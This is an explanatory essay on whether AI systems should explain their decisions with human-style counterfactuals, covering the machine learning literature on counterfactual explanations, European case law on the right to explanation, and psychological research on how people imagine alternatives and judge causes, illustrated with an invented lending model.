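# Should AI Systems Explain Their Actions with Human-Style Counterfactuals?

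## What a counterfactual explanation is and who uses one

A counterfactual explanation is a statement that a system's output would have been different if its input had differed in a stated way. Lenders, employers and hospitals use machine learning models to score people, and a counterfactual is one way to explain a score. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have granted the loan if they had earned more. People explain everyday events the same way ("if you had left earlier you would have caught the train"), and psychologists have found patterns in the alternatives they imagine. A human-style counterfactual follows those patterns in which facts it changes, how much it changes them, and how it compares outcomes. Whether AI systems should explain their actions in that style depends a good deal on who receives the explanation and what that person has to do next.

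Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the idea to machine learning in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a loan applicant is told that the lender refused the loan because their annual income was £30,000, and would have offered it if their income had been £45,000. The general form is: the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned p′ if those variables had had other values and all others had stayed the same.

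A counterfactual explanation describes the model, not the world. Wachter and colleagues adapted the idea from the theory of knowledge, where philosophers ask what someone would believe if some fact were different. A man may trust a colleague because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" correctly explains his trust, even if her star sign is a bad reason for it. In the same way, a counterfactual about income can be true of a lending model whether or not income is related to repaying loans.

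### The definition as a search

Take an invented lender whose model computes

score = 0.04 × income in thousands − 0.5 × missed payments + 0.3 × years at address

and which approves any application that scores 2.0 or more. An applicant has an income of 40,000, one missed payment and two years at her address. Her score is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.7, and the lender refuses her. Three single changes would each have reversed the refusal.

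| Single change | New score |
|---|---|
| Income of 47,500 instead of 40,000 | 1.9 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.0 |
| No missed payment instead of one | 1.6 − 0 + 0.6 = 2.2 |
| Three years at the address instead of two | 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.0 |

To find such changes by machine, write x for the applicant's actual data, f for the model together with its cut-off, y′ for the output she wanted, and d for some measure of distance between two sets of data. The task is then to

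minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) = y′.

The formula describes a search for the altered applicant who is most like the real one, among all those the lender would have approved. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) reviews 39 papers that propose algorithms for this search and treats the formula as their common starting point, to which later work adds further conditions. The search can be done without access to the model's internals, by running the model on altered inputs and checking its outputs.

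The decision boundary is the line between inputs that get different outputs from a model. For the invented lender, it consists of every combination that scores exactly 2.0. A counterfactual is valid if running the altered input through the model changes the output. An income of 45,000 is not enough, since it brings the applicant only to 1.9. An income of 60,000 is valid but more than she needs. A minimal counterfactual is a valid one that differs from the original input as little as possible, by a stated measure of distance. A counterfactual is sparse if it alters few facts. An income of 43,750 together with two and a half years at the address would also bring the applicant to 2.0, but she would have to consider two changes instead of one.

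The phrase "by a stated measure" matters because the choice of measure can change which counterfactual is nearest. If the lender's programmer uses straight-line distance on the raw numbers, the nearest approved applicant has an income of 40,035, has lived 2.26 years at her address and has missed 0.56 of a payment. That answer satisfies the formula, but nobody could use it. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year marks from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned students whose race was 0.3, 0.9 or a negative number. They fixed this by allowing only the two real values. They also got answers that changed fewer features by dividing the size of each change by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. Philosophers have argued for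 decades about what makes one possible world closer than another without reaching agreement, and Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the case at hand.

### Three users of one explanation

The loan applicant in the example may seek recourse, meaning steps that could get her a different decision, or grounds to contest the refusal. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that these two aims call for different counterfactuals. An applicant seeking recourse assumes the model is sound and needs to know which facts she can change to affect a future decision. If she contests the refusal, she suspects an error and wants the lender to revoke the existing decision, so she needs a counterfactual about a fact that the lender recorded wrongly or should not have counted.

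The invented lender's counterfactuals show this distinction. "Three years at the address" is decent recourse, since she need only stay another year, provided that the lender has not changed its model by then, a caveat Verma and colleagues apply to all such advice. "No missed payment" is useless as recourse, because she cannot go back and pay on time. But if she never missed a payment, it is the only one of the three that points her to the mistake in the lender's file. Huang and Grote see little value even in this use, because clerical errors occur at random and nothing ensures that the explanation mentions the faulty entry. A lender that simply showed applicants their records, they argue, would catch more errors.

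Discrimination is even harder to detect with counterfactual explanations. Applicants cannot change most of the facts that a lender is forbidden to use, such as race or sex, so a method built for recourse will leave them out. Testing these facts one at a time is also not enough. Huang and Grote describe a hiring model that would still deny an applicant an interview if only her race were changed to white or only her sex to male, but would grant one if both were changed. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of forbidden facts. The party that issues the explanation also has an interest in which one the applicant sees. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) starts from the fact that several counterfactuals for the same person cross the same decision boundary, and the provider can choose among them. For example,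 a lender that wants to avoid discussing its record-keeping can give the applicant a counterfactual about her income instead.

The loan officer who decides with the model's advice also has to judge whether to follow it this time. Officers often know things that the model does not. Suppose this applicant moved two years ago because her employer relocated. An officer who reads that one more year at the address would have changed the model's advice can reasonably conclude that the model has counted an ordinary job transfer as a sign of instability. The income counterfactual gives the officer no such reason to doubt the advice. Huang and Grote describe a medical case with the same structure, but from the patient's side. A model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan and would not have done so if he ate meat. The pattern is sensible in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but this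 man has thalassaemia, and patients with that condition tend to have too much iron. A reader needs some medical knowledge to see the weak point from the counterfactual, and the doctor is more likely to have it than the patient.

An overseer is a person, or a tool working for a person, who must judge whether an AI system's decisions are sound and predict what it will do next. Examples include an auditor at the lender and a developer looking for bugs. Verma and colleagues mention an image classifier that labelled a husky as a wolf because there was snow in the background. The fault was in a rule that the classifier applied to all its images. An overseer wants to find such rules, and a single applicant's outcome matters only as a clue to them.

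The auditor learns only one point on the decision boundary from "an income of 47,500 would have been enough." All three counterfactuals together let the auditor infer something about the weights, but only if the auditor already knows that the score is a weighted sum and that the applicant fell 0.3 short. An extra 7,500 of income would have made up that 0.3, as would one more year at the address, so the weights are 0.04 per thousand of income and 0.3 per year. For the missed payment, the auditor can conclude only that it lowered the score by at least 0.3, when the true figure is 0.5.

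The law-school network is a real example of what an overseer can miss. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average mark for each of five students. Under their preferred distance measure, the counterfactuals for the three white students changed only the exam score. One of them, for instance, would have been predicted an average mark with a score of 34 instead of 39. For the two black students, the counterfactuals raised the exam score and also changed the student's race. An auditor who read only the white students' explanations would have found them valid and sparse, with no sign that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that it didn't. They recommend using large-scale statistics, rather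 than explanations of individual decisions, to find systematic bias.

So "47,500 would have been enough" can be exactly what an applicant who expects a pay rise needs. The statement is true, but it is of little use to the officer and even less to the auditor, because it doesn't answer their questions.

### What European law asks for

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. They proposed counterfactuals partly as explanations that companies could offer voluntarily, without revealing their algorithms. But on 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the regulation gives people subject to automated decisions a "genuine right to an explanation".

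The case began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract worth €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked how it had reached that result, the agency cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including her score, showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. After years of litigation, a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose. The Vienna court's appointed expert thought that the minimum included the mathematical formula and the value CK had received for each factor.

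The Court of Justice instead held that the person must receive a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so that she can express her view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every computational step is concise and intelligible enough. In a single sentence on counterfactuals, the judges said that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

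That sentence permits such an explanation but does not require it. The operative part of the judgment, which sets out the binding answer, does not mention variations in the data. The looser wording that such information "could in particular be appropriate" comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which is marked as unofficial and not binding on the Court. A lender may therefore have a good argument that a counterfactual satisfies the regulation in a given case, but it has no general assurance of that, and applicants have no general right to demand a counterfactual. The phrase "actually applied" also sets a condition that a counterfactual can fail even if it is easy to understand.

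In October 2026, Germany's top civil court instead required the credit bureau SCHUFA to explain how it weighs each type of data, rejected its general appeal to trade secrecy, and sent four cases back to a court in Dresden, as Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. Before the decision, Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, had described the question in those cases as whether, and how far, SCHUFA must tell people how their scores come about. The judgments attracted little notice because SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model in question, but Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, warns against dismissing them as out of date.

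Anyone who knows the invented lender's three weights and its cut-off can work out every counterfactual for every applicant. As the auditor found, it is only partly possible to work backwards from counterfactuals to the weights and cut-off. But a list of weights leaves the applicant to do the arithmetic, and a complex model may have no fixed weights to list.

### The case for explaining as people do

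Wachter and colleagues argued for counterfactuals on practical grounds. The neural networks of their day already had more than ten million parameters, and human working memory holds about seven items, so they doubted that any account of a network's inner logic could mean much to a layperson. A counterfactual is short and takes little computation, and the person who receives it can act on it. Wachter and colleagues also noted that the nearest counterfactual is not always the most useful, because relevance depends on such things as how readily a fact can change. They suggested giving people several different counterfactuals.

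*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complained that most researchers who built explanation systems relied on their own sense of what a good explanation is. He thought the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help someone who does not. His survey found that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. They are contrastive because a person who asks why something happened wants to know why it happened instead of some other outcome, which Miller calls the foil. They are selective because people expect one or two causes out of many, and social because the explainer fits them to what the listener already believes.

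The contrast makes the explainer's job easier too. An explainer can say why an animal in a picture is a beetle and not a spider by mentioning only its six legs, but would have to cover its eyes and wings as well to say why it is a beetle without any comparison. A counterfactual explanation can be short for the same reason. The refused applicant's foil is approval, so the explanation gives her a change that would lead to approval and leaves out everything else. In *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the evidence from human reasoning, the psychologist Byrne (2019) argues that some counterfactuals help people more than others, and that what psychologists know about the ones people create for themselves should guide which ones AI systems give.

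This is a good argument about listeners, but it is less clear how much we can learn from it about models, and some of the reasons for doubt are in Miller's own survey. He notes that explainers and listeners can have different goals. An explainer who wants to win trust, he writes, may do better to give a less likely explanation that the listener finds more convincing, even though the listener wanted to understand the decision. He also reports that the likelihood of a cause does not correlate strongly with how useful people find the explanation. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, people who had to explain a patient's symptoms tended to prefer a single disease to several, and some of that preference remained even when they had figures showing that the combination was more probable.

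Todd Kulesza and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the case of AI, using a music recommender. They varied how sound the explanations of its song choices were (whether what they stated was correct) and how complete (whether they covered all the causes), then measured how well people understood the system. People understood it best when the explanations were both sound and complete. When explanations had only one of these qualities, completeness helped more than soundness, and people liked sound but incomplete explanations least. A valid counterfactual is a clear example of a sound but incomplete explanation. The result is limited evidence because it comes from one system and one kind of task, but it gives some reason to doubt that a short, true statement will always leave a true impression.

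A valid counterfactual explanation, in the form people find most natural, can still leave someone with a false belief about the model. In the lending case, an applicant who hears that an income of 47,500 would have been enough will naturally suppose that 55,000 would have been enough too. She is right about the invented lender. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) uses a similar example of a bank customer to show that the same inference can be false with a complex model. The decision boundary may bend back, so that someone who raises her income past the suggested figure is refused again.

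## Which facts people change when they imagine an alternative

The search that produced the invented lender's counterfactuals favours changing some facts over others only because of its distance measure. When people imagine how a bad outcome could have been prevented, most choose from the same few changes, even though many others would have worked. Psychologists call the facts people choose to change mutable, and a fact's mutability is how readily people imagine it having been different. *Counterfactual Thought* (Byrne, 2016) reviews the experiments and describes four kinds of fact that people change especially often: exceptions, events under someone's control, actions, and the latest event in a series.

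### Four stories about bad luck

The research goes back to Kahneman and Tversky's *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981), which suggested that people would rather take an unlikely element out of an event than put one in. In the pair's best-known story, a Mr Jones leaves the office at his usual time but drives home by an unusual route. A truck hits his car at an intersection and kills him. Most people say that things would have been different if he had taken his usual route. In another version he takes the usual route but leaves earlier than usual, and most people change the time instead. A different route or a different time would have saved him in both versions, but people change whichever was unusual back to normal. This habit also affects their sympathies. Byrne reports that people feel more sorry for a mugging victim who was walking home by an unusual route, and want a harsher punishment for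 the mugger.

In 1991 the psychologists Girotto, Legrenzi and Rizzo told people about a Mr Bianchi, who came home too late to save his wife from a fatal heart attack. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Regretted Situations Involving Controllable Versus Uncontrollable Events* (Wilkinson, Ball and Alford, 2015) recounts his three delays. He had an asthma attack and stopped to use his inhaler, broke his spectacles and went back to the office for a spare pair, and stopped at a bar for a beer. When people completed a sentence that began "If only", they removed the stop for a beer more often than either of the other delays. Girotto and his colleagues thought people find it easy to picture Mr Bianchi not stopping for a beer and hard to picture him not having an asthma attack.

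However, when people imagine an alternative, they rarely change a controllable action that someone ought to have taken, even if it led to disaster. In a later version of the story, one of the husband's delays is a visit to his elderly parents. He could have skipped the visit as easily as the beer, but people seldom wish he had.

In the story about actions, two investors each lose $1,000. Lisa switches her shares from company A to company B, while Jenny considers switching from B to A but stays with B. People judge that Lisa feels worse. This tendency to expect more regret from acting than from doing nothing may lead to deaths outside the laboratory, since some people refuse a vaccine even when it carries a smaller risk than the illness. But the tendency depends on how far back people look. When they think about college choices that turned out badly, they expect the student who acted to feel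 worse at first, and the student who did nothing to feel worse years later.

In a 1990 story by Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram, two players each toss a coin, and both win $1,000 if the coins match. Alicia tosses heads, then Laura tosses tails, and they both lose. A different toss by either player would have made the coins match, and neither could control her coin. People still expect Laura to feel more guilt, and they blame her more. People prefer to change the latest event only when the events are independent. If each delay on a journey causes the next one, they imagine removing the first.

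These findings suggest that most people would probably say of the lender's refused applicant, "if only she had paid on time". Borrowers usually pay on time and ought to, and she could probably have done so. Under the lender's formula, though, one more year at her address would have reversed the refusal just as surely as paying on time.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who read short stories about strangers, and they may not think the same way about events they live through. In a study that Byrne describes, people chose between envelopes containing an easy or a difficult sum and then failed to solve the sum in time. People who read about the task imagined choosing the other envelope. Those who did it wished for things outside their control, such as more time or a pen and paper. People who watched someone else do the task answered like those who did it. An overseer who reads a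 log of a system's decisions may therefore imagine different alternatives from one who watches the system at work.

### Naming a cause and finding a way out

Suppose the driver who hit Mr Jones was drunk and had swerved across the road. People given these facts name the drunk driver as the cause of the accident. But when they imagine how it could have turned out differently, they still picture Mr Jones taking his usual route home.

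Mandel and Lehman (1996), in *Counterfactual Thinking and Ascriptions of Cause and Preventability*, ran three studies with scenarios of this kind. The counterfactuals that people produced overlapped mainly with their thoughts about how someone might have prevented the outcome. When people judge causes, according to Mandel and Spellman in *When Possibility Informs Reality*, they focus on things that covary with the outcome, meaning things that tend to be present when it happens and absent when it doesn't. Drunk driving covaries with crashes in general, while taking an unusual route does not, even though this crash would not have happened on the usual route.

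People mostly blame whatever caused the outcome, even when they imagine changing something else. In another story, a father, Joe, fails to pick up his son from school, so a neighbour drives the boy home, and a drunk driver crashes into them. People imagine Joe turning up on time, but they blame the drunk driver more.

Thoughts about alternatives and thoughts about causes influence each other. Byrne describes a runner who took a painkiller, suffered fatigue as a side effect and lost her race. People more readily called the painkiller the cause if they knew of another drug without side effects than if the other drug would have tired her too. So an available alternative can make something seem more like a cause, although people don't judge causes solely by the alternatives that come to mind.

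A counterfactual explanation of a model's output describes a change that would have avoided the result. It doesn't necessarily identify something that generally goes with that result. A loan officer could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have been approved had she lived at her address longer, even if short residence accounted for very few of the lender's refusals. An auditor who concluded that short residence caused the refusal, in the everyday sense of "caused", would be making the same mistake as someone who said the unusual route, rather than the drunk driver, caused the crash.

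### Ready-made alternatives or likely ones

Researchers disagree about why people settle on these facts. Byrne favours an account based on mental models, which are simplified representations of how things are or could be. On this view, someone thinking counterfactually keeps two models in mind, one of what happened and one of the alternative. In one experiment people read "If there had been roses in the shop, there would have been lilies." Afterwards they were quick to read both that the shop had neither flower and that it had both. Working memory is limited, so people build few models, and they use an alternative that their model of the facts already contains. Lisa's story contains one, because she used to own shares in company A. Jenny's past and present are the same, so a reader has to invent an alternative.

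If that is right, adding a different alternative to the story should remove each habit, and it does. In one variant of the coin game, the first player tosses heads, but a technical hitch stops play. When play restarts, she tosses tails and the second player tosses heads. People now change the first toss, because they have already seen it come out the other way. In another story, a gambler who usually places a medium bet places a small one. People who know that a large bet would have paid better wish he had bet large, although that would have been just as unusual for him.

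The main rival explanation is that people imagine what was likely to happen, or what was likely to change the outcome. Some evidence supports this. In one game, a contestant called Sam had to pick the winning door out of three and then answer a trivia question. People held him more responsible for losing if he had nearly picked the winning door and knew the topic of the question behind it. But Byrne points out that the least likely thing in Mr Jones's story is that two vehicles reached the same spot at the same moment, and nobody changes that. Tourists who survived the 2004 tsunami in South-East Asia likewise didn't dwell on how very unlikely it was that they had chosen that resort for that week.

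The objection is weaker than it looks, at least against versions that start from a causal model of the event. The meeting of the two vehicles follows from both drivers' routes and timings, so a person can't change it by itself, and changing the route changes the meeting too. These models have more trouble with an experiment on a simple device in which either of two components, A and B, makes C work. In the standard mathematical treatment, imagining C switched off leaves A as it was. But people said that if C had not been working, A would not have been working either. They altered the causes of the fact they had changed, whereas Wachter and colleagues' general form for a counterfactual explanation keeps every other variable the same.

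### Sampling what is normal

In *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, Icard and Knobe (2016) propose that people sample the ways an event might have gone, since nobody could check them all. In their account, a few alternatives come to mind, partly by chance, and normal ones come to mind more often. An event is normal to the extent that it fits what usually happens (a statistical norm) and what ought to happen (a prescriptive norm). For example, a sunny winter in Oregon breaks a statistical norm, while police who deny a suspect her rights break a prescriptive norm, even in a place where they do it every day.

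A story about pens shows why the theory needs to account for what is permitted as well as what is common. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take and professors may not, though in practice both do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem. They say this much less often when the rules allow professors to take pens, even though professors take them equally often in both versions. In another variant, professors had always taken pens and assistants never had, so the assistant did something unusual while the professor broke the rule. People still mostly named the professor as the cause.

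Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, turned this proposal into a measure of how strongly people will regard one event, C, as the cause of another. It works like this. A person imagines a case, and C is present in it with a probability that reflects how normal C is. If C is absent, the person keeps the other facts as they really were and checks whether the outcome disappears. This is a test of whether C was necessary. If C is present, the person lets the other facts vary and checks whether the outcome still occurs, which is a test of whether C was sufficient. The strength of C is the share of these checks that come out positive over many imagined cases:

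strength of C = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

Suppose a bank's fraud filter stops a payment only if it is both foreign and online. One payment in ten is foreign, nine in ten are online, and the two are unrelated. The filter has just stopped a foreign online payment.

The fact that the payment was foreign has a necessity of 1, because the filter lets domestic online payments through. Its sufficiency is 0.9, because the filter stops a foreign payment only if it is also online, and nine payments in ten are. Its strength is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The fact that the payment was online also has a necessity of 1, but its sufficiency is only 0.1, because few payments are foreign. Its strength is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The filter treats the two facts alike, and changing either would have let the payment through, but a person who reasons this way will say that the filter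 stopped the payment because it was foreign.

If the filter instead stops any payment that is foreign or online, either fact is enough to stop a payment that is both, so neither is necessary. Each has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, so its strength equals its probability, which is 0.1 for foreign and 0.9 for online. The order has reversed, and the common fact now seems to be the cause. But "If it had not been online, the filter would have let it through" is false, because the payment was also foreign. Any valid counterfactual explanation has to change both facts.

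Psychologists already knew that people favour the abnormal event as the cause when an outcome needs two events together. Icard and colleagues tested a new prediction, that people favour the normal event when either one is enough. In their first experiment, 426 people read stories about Billy and Suzy. In one, a motion detector goes off after both walk into a room, and in some versions Billy was not supposed to be there. People then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. When the outcome needed both people, the average rating was 5.61 if Billy had broken a rule and 3.37 if he had not. When one person was enough, breaking a rule lowered his average rating from 4.18 to 3.25. A second experiment, with 370 people, replaced broken rules with unlikely events. Unlikely events got higher ratings than likely ones when the outcome needed both events (5.58 against 4.58)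 and lower ratings when either was enough (3.89 against 4.67).

The reversal is good evidence because blame alone can't easily explain it. If people were only looking for someone to blame, they should never rate a rule-breaker as less of a cause than a person who did nothing wrong. Blame may still have some influence. Breaking a rule raised Billy's rating least in the one story with a happy ending, which might mean that people dislike crediting a wrongdoer with a good result. The experiments confirm which way the ratings move, but Icard and colleagues did not test whether people really draw samples.

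Under this measure, the strength of one event also depends on how normal another event is. In an earlier study by Kominsky and others, a player called Alex wins a board game if his coin comes up heads and his two dice total more than a set number. The total is more than 2 in 35 of 36 rolls, which gives the coin a strength of 0.99, but more than 11 in only 1 of 36, which lowers the coin's strength to 0.51. Alex tosses heads and rolls a 12 in both versions, but people were less inclined to credit the coin when he needed more than 11. When Alex needs only one of the two, heads or a high enough roll, the coin's strength is 0.5 for both thresholds, and people's ratings didn't change either.

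### Staying close to what happened

In *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, Quillien and Lucas think that people prefer alternatives that are both likely and close to the facts. Suppose that Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes. In the first box, one ball in ten is green, in the second, four in ten are blue, and the rest in both are black. She draws a green ball and a blue ball, and wins because both are coloured. If people imagined only what usually happens, the most natural alternative would be that she drew two black balls, which Quillien and Lucas find odd.

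The account of closeness comes from a model that Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp published in 2015. The model adds one number, the stability s, between 0 and 1. For each background fact, a person imagining an alternative keeps what really happened with probability s, and otherwise picks a value at random according to how often each value occurs. With s at 0.5, someone thinking about the foreign online payment will imagine it as foreign with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and as online with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

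Quillien and Lucas then replace the tests of necessity and sufficiency with an effect size, the average difference a fact makes to the outcome across the imagined cases. In simple situations like the payment filter, the effect size equals the correlation between the fact and the outcome. When the filter requires both facts, nearly all the imagined payments are online, so whether the filter stops a payment depends almost entirely on whether it is foreign. Under both rules, the effect size ranks the facts in the same order as the tests of necessity and sufficiency.

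| Rule and measure | Foreign (1 in 10) | Online (9 in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts required, Icard and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Both facts required, Quillien and Lucas with s = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Either fact enough, Icard and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Either fact enough, Quillien and Lucas with s = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

Quillien and Lucas needed more complicated games to tell the two measures apart. In one, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and wins with three or more coloured balls. In two of the urns, one ball in ten is coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The player draws a coloured ball from all four, so no single draw was necessary for the win. With necessity at zero, the older measure is higher for the likely draws, whereas the correlation is higher for the unlikely ones. The 37 participants gave the unlikely draws an average of 6.45 and the likely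 draws 5.35, on a scale from 1 to 9.

Another pair of studies tested whether closeness matters. To win, a player needed at least two coloured balls from three urns, where the chances of drawing one were 5, 50 and 95 per cent. One group of 275 people saw the player draw three coloured balls. They rated the 50 per cent urn most responsible for the win, at 6.57, ahead of the 5 per cent urn at 5.67 and the 95 per cent urn at 5.20. A second group of 267 saw the player miss on the 95 per cent urn and win with the other two. They rated the 5 per cent urn highest, at 7.44, against 6.42 for the 50 per cent urn. The rules and urns were the same for both groups, so the ratings differed because of how one draw had gone. The model predicts this if people imagine cases close to the real one.

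Quillien and Lucas's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the average ratings in this pair of studies, compared with 0.67 for the older measure and 0.25 for a version of their model without closeness. But these correlations were calculated from only five averages, and the researchers had set the stability at 0.73 partly to fit those averages, so the reversal between the groups is stronger evidence than the 0.99 correlation.

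### Where the models fall short

These games have known odds and fixed rules. *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a less clear-cut case, in which 47 students learned about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually produces B, and either B or C usually produces D, but any of these links can fail, and B or D can occasionally appear for other reasons. The students first judged ordinary probabilities, such as how likely a mouse without B is to have A. They then learned the hormones of five particular mice and judged what would have been likely if one or more of them had been different. They also rated how far each hormone explained the presence or absence of D. Each student made 56 judgments, enough to fit the models to individuals as well as to the group.

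Rehder and colleagues compared four models. One was Lucas and Kemp's, with Quillien's effect size added for the ratings of causes. Two new models represented people as starting from the real case and moving away from it in a limited number of random steps. The steps changed the hormones themselves in one model and the hidden background conditions that determine them in the other. The fourth model left out what had happened to the particular mouse, so every counterfactual question became an ordinary question about probability.

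Lucas and Kemp's model best fitted about 40 per cent of the students, the new model that alters background conditions best fitted 29 per cent, and the new model that alters the hormones directly best fitted only 10 per cent. The first two did almost equally well overall, so the experiment can't show whether people sample step by step. The model that ignores the facts of the case best fitted the remaining 21 per cent, so these students hardly distinguished "what if this mouse had lacked B?" from "what are mice without B like?"

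The two leading models reproduced the average answers well, with correlations of about 0.95. For individual students, the average correlation fell to 0.73 for ratings of causes and 0.64 for counterfactual judgments. The models also got some of the averages wrong. When a mouse had all four hormones, students rated the hormones as stronger causes of D than either model predicted, especially hormone A, which acts only through B. For the two mice that had C but lacked B, students thought D would have been less likely without C than the models predicted. In the models, B could have been present in the imagined mouse, but the students seem to have assumed that it would stay absent.

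Designers therefore have no finished formula for making an AI system produce human-style counterfactuals. The order in which people rank two simple causes is fairly predictable, but how closely a given person sticks to the facts is not, with fitted stability ranging from about zero for some students to above 0.75 for others. A system that used one stability setting for everyone would match the average listener but not many individuals.

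### What the habits are for

People imagine alternatives largely so that they can do better next time. Van Hoeck, Watson and Barbey (2015), in *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*, describe a job applicant who is rejected after an interview, infers that more preparation would have helped, and prepares more for the next one. In experiments that Byrne reviews, people who thought about how they could have done better on a set of anagrams worked longer on the next set and did better. Pilots who had come close to an accident imagined what they could have done differently and made specific plans to prevent a recurrence. For this purpose, it makes sense to imagine changing one's own controllable actions rather than things like the weather. People also use counterfactuals to decide whether someone could and should have acted otherwise, and so whether to blame them. They also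 use them to console or excuse, as when someone thinks they would have solved a puzzle with more time.

The loan applicant who wants recourse is in much the same position as the job applicant, but these habits are less suited to an overseer's task. None of them evolved to describe a machine's decision rule, and that rule need not follow the distinctions they depend on. A lending model can give weight to a fact that is ordinary, that nobody controls and that no norm forbids. People find it hard to imagine such a fact being different, so an explainer that copied their habits would seldom mention it.

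The best argument on the other side comes from Quillien and Lucas, who think that people look for causes that generalise, meaning causes that would have led to the same outcome even if the circumstances had been somewhat different. Such causes help with prediction, which is also part of an overseer's job. For the payment filter that stops only foreign online payments, "because it was foreign" is a good guide to ordinary business. An overseer who concludes that the filter stops all foreign payments will be wrong only about those made in person, which are one payment in a hundred. But this error rate depends on the mix of payments. If the bank starts issuing cards to tourists who pay in foreign shops, the overseer will more often expect the filter to stop payments that it lets through, even though the filter hasn't changed.

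## Choosing which counterfactual to report

The invented lender's refusal has three true explanations that each involve a single change, and many more that combine smaller changes. A person explaining the refusal would probably mention the missed payment, because it was unusual and the applicant could have avoided it. A distance search may choose a different explanation. Suppose the lender's programmer divides each change by that feature's typical variation: 15 for income in thousands, 1 for missed payments and 4 for years at the address.

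| Single change | Distance |
|---|---|
| 7.5 thousand more income | 7.5 / 15 = 0.5 |
| One missed payment fewer | 1 / 1 = 1 |
| One more year at the address | 1 / 4 = 0.25 |

The search reports the address, and the change that people would mention first comes last.

The difference matters to an auditor who suspects that the model is unfair to recent immigrants. The model has no field for nationality, but recent arrivals can't have lived at an address in the country for long, so years at the address may act as a stand-in. If the auditor reads only that the applicant would have got the loan had she paid on time, the model seems to penalise late payers, which most lenders would defend. That statement doesn't show, as the address counterfactual would, that two people with the same income and payment record can get different answers because one of them moved more recently.

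However, the distance search selected the address because the programmer had set that scale at 4. With any scale below 2, the extra year would have added more than 0.5 to the distance, and the search would have reported the income instead.

A single decision by a real model can have many counterfactuals to choose from. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used a common type of model on a public dataset of German loan applicants with 20 features each. They found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every applicant.

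### Filters and diverse sets

Most designers narrow the choice with filters. A common one allows only actionable features, those the person can change, so the search may alter the size of a loan but not the applicant's age. Some filters also restrict the direction of a change, since nobody can reduce the number of years they have owned a home.

An actionability filter and the human preference for controllable events sound similar but can select different counterfactuals. People would imagine having made the missed payment, but a filter built for recourse removes that option because the payment is in the past, leaving the income and the address.

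Another approach is to report a varied set. DiCE (short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Ramaravind Mothilal and colleagues published in 2020, searches for several counterfactuals together. It favours sets whose members are close to the real case on average but far from each other. For two counterfactuals at a distance D from each other, the diversity score is

1 − 1/(1 + D)²

which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

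Suppose the lender wants to report two of its three single changes. The income and address counterfactuals are 0.75 apart, so their diversity is 0.67, and their average distance from the applicant is 0.375. The missed payment and address counterfactuals are 1.25 apart, with a diversity of 0.80 and an average distance of 0.625. If the programmer gives distance half the weight of diversity, the pair with the missed payment scores slightly higher, 0.490 to 0.486. If the programmer weights distance and diversity equally, the pair with the income scores higher, 0.30 to 0.18. The choice of weight, which has nothing to do with how the model makes its decisions, therefore determines whether the auditor hears about the missed payment or the income.

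People seem to like actionable explanations. Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2022), in *One counterfactual does not make an explanation*, asked people to choose between pairs of counterfactuals, one about a direct cause and the other about something easier to act on. For example, a person would have avoided heartburn if they had had less stomach acid, or if they had eaten a banana. In 49 usable questionnaires, people chose the option they themselves found more actionable in 402 of 637 answers. The preference was clear for heartburn (70 per cent) and a car accident (64 per cent), but the result for a loan (57 per cent) could be due to chance.

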